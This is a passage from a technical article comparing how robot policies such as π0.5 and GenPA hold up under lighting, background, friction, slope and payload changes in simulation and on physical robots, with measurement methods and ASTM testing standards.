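| Table texture | Covered with a tablecloth | 25.7% | 35.0% |
| Lighting | Room light off | 26.3% | 37.3% |
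| Background | Cubes and fruit added | 29.0% | 39.0% |

With physical data only, a new starting pose hurt performance most, followed by a new camera position. OpenVLA-OFT was also weakest on these two families of perturbations in LIBERO-Plus. The policies and tasks differ, so this agreement only loosely supports the simulated order. The effects of the three mildest perturbations are too close to rank. Each factor also had only one severity level, and moving the camera half as far might have hurt performance less than the tablecloth did.

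The simulated demonstrations varied the same six factors, and training on them reduced the average drop from 13 points to 8, so the simulated changes resembled the physical ones closely enough to be useful for training. Zhang and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.887 between simulated and physical success across the ten tasks, but they measured it under nominal conditions, so it doesn't show how well the simulator reproduces the effect of any individual factor. Their simulator's friction and mass values are guesses by a vision-language model, so it would need measured values before anyone used it to test slippery or heavy objects.

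### What "lighting" means

*GENPA* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four policies on unplugging a USB connector and inserting it into another port, with 50 trials per policy in each of three conditions. For "background", the team added distracting objects such as a game controller. For "lighting", they switched off the room lights and lit the scene with a phone's LED. They also ran the same methods, trained on different tasks, on LIBERO-Plus.

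| Policy | Background, simulated | Lighting, simulated | Nominal, physical | Background, physical | Lighting, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenPA | 82.4% | 98.0% | 92% | 90% | 52% |
| ImageWAM | 88.5% | 97.6% | 92% | 80% | 38% |
| π0.5 | 96.5% | 96.7% | 74% | 76% | 24% |
| Fast-WAM | 66.9% | 97.1% | 68% | 64% | 18% |

In simulation, lighting changes hurt every policy less than background changes did, though only slightly less for π0.5. On the robot, lighting changes were much more harmful than background changes for all four policies. The ranking of policies also changed, with π0.5 first under background changes in simulation but third on the robot. This doesn't prove that the simulator was wrong, because the tasks and perturbations differ. "Background" means new surfaces in LIBERO-Plus and extra objects in the physical test. Still, an operator who assumed that conditions with the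 same label were equivalent would have been badly misled about how the policies would perform in a dark room.

With 50 trials, GenPA's drop from 92% to 52% is far too large to be due to chance. Its 14-point lead over ImageWAM under the LED is only about 1.4 standard errors, so it is still unclear which policy performs better under that light.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, dimmed the camera images instead of the room lights. They halved the red, green and blue values of each image before the policy received it, both in simulation and on the robot. On each of four physical tasks, they ran every method for 20 trials with normal images and 20 with dimmed ones. Several tests called "lighting" have now produced very different results for π0.5.

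| Test | What changed | Nominal | Changed light | Drop, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus, run by Deng and colleagues | Simulated colour, direction, highlights and shadows | 96.9% | 96.7% | 0.2 |
| Yang and colleagues, simulation | Pixel values halved | 61.5% | 61.5% | 0 |
| Zhang and colleagues, physical | Room light off | 32.7% | 26.3% | 6.4 |
| Yang and colleagues, physical | Pixel values halved | 50.0% | 38.8% | 11.3 |
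| Deng and colleagues, physical | Room lights off, phone LED on | 74.0% | 24.0% | 50.0 |

Halving pixel values is easy to reproduce exactly but imitates a dark room poorly. Cameras normally store brightness on a curved scale, so half the stored value corresponds to about a fifth of the light. A real camera would compensate for that loss with a longer exposure, which adds blur, or more amplification, which adds noise. Halving pixel values also doesn't reproduce how shadows and highlights shift when a light source moves.

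Even the two tests with the room lights off are hard to compare. π0.5 dropped about 6 points in one and 50 in the other. The difference could come from light through a window, the harsh beam of the LED or the precision needed to insert a USB plug. Neither team reports a light reading, so readers can't tell what caused it.

In the pixel test, the touch study's four main methods ranked in the same order in simulation and on the robot when images were dimmed, but their order by points lost differed. π0.5 lost nothing in simulation and the most on the robot, though that loss amounts to nine trials in 80 and could easily be chance.

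### Setting and measuring the four factors

To measure friction, an evaluator can put the robot's foot or fingertip material under a weighted sled and pull it horizontally with a force gauge. The friction coefficient is the pull at which the sled starts to move, divided by the sled's weight. A 5 kg sled weighs 49 N, so if it starts moving at 19.6 N, the coefficient is 0.40. The evaluator can check this by tilting the surface until the sled slides, which should happen at about 21.8°, since tan 21.8° = 0.40. An error of one degree changes the coefficient by about 0.02. Water dries and oil spreads, so it makes sense to measure before and after each block of trials.

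Entering a floor's measured friction coefficient into a simulator may not reproduce the floor's friction. Simulators usually assign a coefficient to each of the two surfaces in contact and combine them by a rule. With 1.0 for the foot and 0.4 for the floor, MuJoCo by default uses the larger value, 1.0, while PhysX, the engine behind Isaac Gym, uses the average, 0.7. Simulating the sled pull used to measure the real floor would reveal the mismatch.

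The evaluator should measure slope with a digital inclinometer, both along and across the ramp. The robot should be standing on the ramp during the readings, because boards sag under its weight. Reports need to state whether slopes are in degrees or percent, since a 15% gradient is 8.5°.

For payload, a scale gives the mass, but the report also needs its position. With a walking robot's front feet on one scale and its back feet on another, the centre of mass lies behind the front feet by

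x = L × back reading/(front reading + back reading)

where L is the distance between the two pairs of feet. If they are 40 cm apart and the scales read 9 kg in front and 6 kg behind, x is 16 cm. For an arm, the evaluator can record the load's distance from the wrist.

A light meter measures illuminance, the amount of light that reaches a surface, in lux. Illuminance from a small source falls with the square of the distance, so moving a phone's light from 50 cm to 1 m away cuts it to a quarter. Readings at several points on the table, with the lamp's position and colour, would let another laboratory repeat a condition like GenPA's. The evaluator should also record or fix the camera's exposure and amplification, because automatic settings can hide part of a change in lighting. The simulator's operators can then match their images to a photograph of a standard grey card.

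### What test standards ask for

ASTM International, a standards organisation, publishes a practice, F3218, for documenting the environment in tests of driverless ground vehicles. It covers lighting, emissions that could disturb sensors, temperature, humidity, electrical interference, air quality, the ground surface and boundaries. Testers also document whether conditions are static or change during the test. A policy evaluator could adopt most of this list and add the payload. F3218 is a guide to record-keeping, so the accompanying test method has to specify the number of trials.

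ASTM's test methods for emergency-response robots, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology helped develop, specify ramps, stairs and uneven terrain that different laboratories can build to the same design. The methods suit remotely operated robots, so a result reflects the human driver as well as the machine. A laboratory could, however, run a learned policy on the same ramps.

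These mobility tests mainly determine whether the robot can cross the terrain at a specified level of statistical significance, so the number of repetitions depends on the reliability and confidence required. If the robot succeeds in all n trials, its reliability is at least R with confidence 1 − Rⁿ. Showing 80% reliability with 80% confidence takes eight successes in a row, or 14 trials if one may fail. Showing 95% reliability with 95% confidence takes 59 successes in a row.

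A pass mark like this suits a buyer who wants a minimum level of performance, but it detects regressions poorly. If an update lowered a policy's success rate on a ramp from 95% to 85%, the new version would still pass the eight-trial test 27% of the time, and the old version would fail it 34% of the time.
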